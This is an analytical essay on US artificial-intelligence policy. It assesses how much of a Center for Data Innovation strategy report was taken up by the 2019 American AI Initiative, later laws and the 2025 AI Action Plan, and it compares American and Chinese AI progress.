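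By late 2026 it had not done so. The research group Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Other measures suggest a closer race. Business Today (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Fortune* that the index compares models by their Arena scores, which come from people's votes between rival answers. The findings are compatible, since a small difference in scores can still take months to make up.

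China is strongest in open-weight models. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. Since the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, China's lag is probably now shorter than its seven-month average.

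The gap in hardware is far larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, partly because American export controls limit its access to advanced technology. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028. The asset manager Aberdeen Investments says in *Who's winning the AI race?* that American firms have 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese firms have 10 percent.

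Computing hardware is the largest gap in New's account of the competition. He names data, skills and research as the key inputs to AI, and none of his 40 recommendations concerns chips or computing capacity. The omission is hard to excuse as bad luck, because the Chinese plan he summarises listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses.

New was more accurate about adoption. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese industrial policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Beijing aimed to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services, rather than to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. Rogelberg notes that China also installs more industrial robots than any other country. If the users of AI gain more than its developers, as New argues, China may be doing better than a comparison of the best models suggests.

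### Is it a race?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, objected to the idea of a national AI race in JURIST's *President Trump and the Myth of American AI* (2019). He was criticising the executive order behind the American AI Initiative, but much of his argument also applies to New. Calo saw AI as a set of techniques developed by researchers in many countries, so he could not tell what "American AI" meant. He also thought talk of a race led to bad policy. The Commerce Department had proposed restricting exports of machine learning, which he thought made sense only if one country's gain was another's loss. The order also suggested giving American citizens priority for AI research support, although engineering departments depended on foreign students and staff.

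New treats AI as a race less consistently than his critics or his headlines suggest. He and Cianciolo had written of a "global race for dominance", but in the report he says the United States need not be the only leader, international collaboration can be very useful, and fair competition would push firms everywhere to innovate. Like Calo, he wanted more foreign researchers in American companies, though partly to keep them from working for competitors abroad.

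The Center for Data Innovation later argued, sensibly, that countries do compete for market share and military strength, but that scientific results spread and many applications help everyone. For example, Chinese and American researchers had worked together to build a system that diagnosed common childhood illnesses, using the records of 600,000 Chinese patients to develop it. Open-weight models are a larger-scale example, since an American company can download a Chinese model and build on it.

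Calo's objection is weaker for chips and weapons, where one country can deny another something it needs. But New also overstates the military case. He overlooks the Soviet Union when he writes in his conclusion that the United States faces a true global competitor for military pre-eminence for the first time since before the Second World War.

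## How much of the report did the American AI Initiative and later policy adopt?

On 11 February 2019, ten weeks after New's report came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. Like the report, the order covered research, data, skills and regulation. But it added no money and barely addressed the government's own use of AI, the subject of 14 of New's 40 recommendations. Congress later passed several measures he had asked for, though it had started on two of them before he published. Policy on visas for foreign workers went against his recommendations.

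### Did the report influence the order?

The American AI Initiative and later policy probably adopted little of the report, because the administration was already working on its own plans. The Select Committee on AI writes that the administration told it in August 2018 to update the 2016 research plan. On 4 December, the day New's report came out, Lynne Parker of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy spoke at an ITIF event and promised the update for the spring, according to Nextgov's *White House plans spring release of AI research strategy* (2018). Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Arrives This Spring* lists what she said the strategy would cover: priorities for research investment, preparing workers for AI, and preserving the country's technological advantage. All three appear in the February 2019 order, and she is unlikely to have taken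 them from a report published the day she spoke.

The Center did comment formally on the update to the research plan. Its filing, New's *AI RFI Responses* (2018), is dated 26 October, the last day for public comments according to NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018). The filing was one of nearly 50 responses. The updated plan, published in June 2019, kept all seven of the 2016 strategies and added an eighth on public-private partnerships. The filing had not proposed such a strategy, but it had asked for research into ways for public and private bodies to share data.

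The Select Committee says that the responses informed its update, but that does not show that New's report shaped the order. The order does not mention the Center, and the Center claimed no credit in its statement welcoming the order. No public document appears to trace any part of the order to New.

### The order and the report compared

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), requires research agencies to treat AI as a priority and to "budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization". It doesn't specify an amount, so an agency could comply by taking money from other research. New wanted at least $200 million more a year for NSF. No executive order could have granted that, because only Congress can appropriate money, but the president could have promised to ask Congress for the money.

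The order also requires agencies to report each year which programmes the priority covers and roughly how much they will spend on them. This resembles New's proposal for a separate AI budget line at the Pentagon.

The order went further than New on computing. It directed six agency heads, including the secretaries of defence and energy, to give AI projects priority on high-performance computers, and it required recommendations on cloud computing for federally funded research.

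The order's longest section is about data. It requires agencies to review their data and models, document them better and look for ways to give outside researchers more access. It gave the White House budget office, OMB, 90 days to ask the public which data they wanted. New would have welcomed all this, but his proposals also covered data held outside the government. The order does not provide for data trusts or include a plan to encourage companies to share data. Its closest provision is an instruction to explore "appropriate controls" on access to sensitive data.

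On skills, the order gives AI priority within existing fellowship and service programmes and gives preference to American citizens where the law allows. New proposed creating fellowships limited to citizens and permanent residents, along with a higher cap on H-1B visas, but the order does not mention visas. It includes awards for early-career university faculty in AI, as the Center had requested in October, but does not require recipients to stay in academia.

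The section on regulation is closest to New's thinking. It gave OMB 180 days to issue a memorandum on how agencies should approach AI, including how to reduce barriers to its use while protecting civil liberties and privacy. The final version came out in November 2020, about 15 months late. According to *U.S. AI Policy Report Card* (Omaar, 2022), the Center's own review of federal policy, the memorandum tells agencies to analyse the problem before they regulate and to consider not regulating at all. New would have liked that, but the memorandum left out the Federal Trade Commission, because executive orders do not bind independent agencies. This was a large gap. American Action Forum's *What’s in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) calls the FTC the most important regulator of AI, and New had specifically wanted consumer-protection regulators to adopt algorithmic accountability.

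The order falls furthest short of the report on the government's own use of AI. It mentions training for federal workers and has the Select Committee lend its expertise to a council on government technology, but it sets no adoption targets, funds no pilots and does not change purchasing rules. The plans it requires from agencies concern research priorities, education and regulation. It does not direct agencies to submit plans for using AI in their missions, although Gregory Allen, an expert at CNAS, said it did. A second order, Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, encouraged agencies to use AI.

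The order also calls for an action plan, possibly classified, to protect America's advantage in AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". New never proposed one, which is surprising because he thought it safe to assume that China would steal American technology. His two trade recommendations oppose other countries' limits on data flows and their demands to see source code. The recommendations would help American companies sell abroad but would do little to stop theft at home.

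### Was it a strategy, and where was the money?

The Center for Data Innovation welcomed the order in a statement by its director, Daniel Castro. He said the order would help the United States keep pace with China, but that to be "transformative" it had to do more than "reprogram existing funds". He called for significant funding increases from Congress, rapid adoption of AI within government, light-touch regulation and reform of worker training. He also opposed export restrictions, which were a likely use of the protection plan. New does not appear to have commented publicly.

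Castro's complaint about money was common. In *Trump’s Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money* (2019), Vanian contrasted the order with France's commitment of nearly $1.85 billion and Britain's of $1.3 billion. He also quoted Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted research on retraining low-wage workers who lose their jobs. In CNAS's *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019), Paul Scharre warned against "cannibalizing other science funding" to pay for AI.

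The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, was less concerned. It pointed out that total research funding could be about right but badly distributed, in which case moving money to AI would be the correct remedy. This is a fair reply to Castro and New, but the order doesn't settle the question, because it directs agencies to favour AI without addressing what they would give up.

The order calls the Initiative "a coordinated Federal Government strategy", but it did not meet New's own test for one, because it lacked most of his provisions. Parker had reasonably objected to New's premise on the day he published, telling her audience that "you don't need everything written down in a PDF", as FedScoop's *The Center for Data Innovation wants an AI national strategy* reported.

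Many outsiders still thought the country lacked a strategy. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence then at CNAS, described the order, the Pentagon's new AI strategy and other recent steps as "separate and distinct actions" that the government had yet to combine into a national plan. A month after the order, Sherman (2019) published *Why the U.S. Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which had nearly the same title as New's report. VentureBeat's *White House calls for collaboration with businesses and international allies* (2019) reported that criticism continued in June, when more than 30 other countries had strategies. In December, Foreign Policy's *The United States Needs a Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) praised the Initiative's "comprehensive vision" but still called for a strategy involving the whole of society.

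### What agencies did

In late 2022, researchers at Stanford University checked whether the government had met 45 requirements from Executive Order 13859, Executive Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act of 2020. According to Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), they could verify from public sources that it had met fewer than 40 percent of them. Of the 41 agencies they examined for plans on regulating AI, 36 had published none.

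Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, since the 2019 order required them only to send their plans to OMB. But nearly four years had passed, and unpublished plans do little to reassure companies about future regulation.

Stanford HAI's follow-up, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), found a much better record under President Biden. Under the 2019 order, 12 percent of agencies had published plans, while 86 percent met a similar requirement in a 2024 OMB memorandum. The two groups of agencies differ, and an agency could meet the later requirement by declaring that it did not use AI, so the improvement is probably smaller than the difference between these figures. Even so, 65 percent of agencies did not specifically ask for AI funding in their 2025 budget requests, and 89 percent of publicly named chief AI officers held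 the post in addition to another job.

### The recommendations since 2019

New's most clearly adopted recommendation was that agencies publish non-sensitive data in machine-readable form by default. The OPEN Government Data Act made this a requirement in January 2019, soon after his report, but he can claim little credit because the House had passed a version of the act in November 2017.

In 2020 Congress also passed the AI in Government Act, which New had endorsed as a bill. It set up a centre at the General Services Administration (GSA) to help agencies use AI, and required a study of the skills their staff would need. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI research, education and infrastructure, and required agencies to build a network of research institutes. NSF added 11 institutes in 2021, at a cost of over $220 million. They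 are similar to the shared institutes New had proposed, although he wanted the Commerce Department to set them up and focus them on applications in particular industries.

NSF's AI budget grew substantially. Omaar puts it at $639 million in fiscal year 2021, with a request for $744.7 million in 2022. New's figure of $122 million for 2017 covered only "core" AI research, and the later totals may include other work, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth. Even so, NSF probably received the extra $200 million he wanted. Omaar, writing for the Center, still rated federal support for research as below what the country needed and asked for $4 billion in 2023 across all civilian agencies, more than double the $1.7 billion requested for 2022.

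Computing for researchers became a separate programme, the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics and students access to computers and data their universities could not afford. By August 2026 it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organisations.

Policymakers did not adopt some of New's other recommendations. In 2022 Omaar repeated, almost word for word, his request for awards to keep up to 1,000 AI researchers in universities. She also wanted agencies to set aside perhaps half a percent of their operating budgets for AI pilots, a more precise version of his "venture capital funds". Regulators had not embraced algorithmic accountability either, since she was still recommending it.

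New wanted the research tax credit raised to 20 percent, but it stayed at 14 percent. From 2022, the 2017 tax law required companies to spread deductions for research costs over five years. Omaar estimates that this cut the overall subsidy from about 9 percent to 4 percent. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States but did not raise the credit.

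Foreign workers fared worse under later policy. The annual H-1B cap was still 85,000 in 2022, when employers submitted 308,000 registrations. In September 2025 President Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new petitions. A large AI company can afford that for a valued engineer, but a startup or a hospital would find it much harder. *Fortune* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI and Nvidia were paying the fee as their application numbers rose sharply.

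Agencies made progress on purchasing after a slow start. GSA now negotiates access to commercial AI systems on behalf of other agencies, which should spare them some of the delays that New described. But the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. Recent rules have also added work for sellers. The Atlantic Council notes that a December 2025 OMB memorandum on "unbiased AI principles" set further purchasing and transparency requirements for the language models that agencies use.

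### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which is much closer than the 2019 order to the strategy New called for. It makes 103 recommendations under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Like New's report, it covers research, skills, regulation and the government's own use of AI, but it also gives a great deal of space to data centres, electricity and computer chips, which New's report did not.

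The plan's trade policy is also more ambitious than New's. In a CNAS commentary (2025), Janet Egan describes a shift from mainly restricting American AI technology to promoting it overseas. Castro had opposed export restrictions in 2019, so this shift partly brought policy closer to the Center's position. But the administration has not made major changes to the Biden-era controls on advanced chips, according to the Wilson Center's audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

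New made no recommendation about state regulation of AI, which is a newer concern in federal policy. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

The audit gives the status of the plan's recommendations on 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
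| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

This looks better than the record Stanford found in 2022, but the two studies measure different things. The Wilson Center counts a recommendation as complete when an agency has produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a new programme, whether or not it has had any effect. Some of the 33 unverifiable items, particularly those on national security, may be under way in secret.

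The audit finds the most progress where one department can act alone, and much less where the work depends on construction, money from Congress or agreements with companies and foreign governments. For example, the Energy Department has chosen federal sites for data centres, but the audit could not attribute any completed data centre to the plan. On retraining, the one subject on which New recommended almost nothing, the Labor Department has announced about $50 million in grants, but there is little evidence so far of how many workers they have trained.
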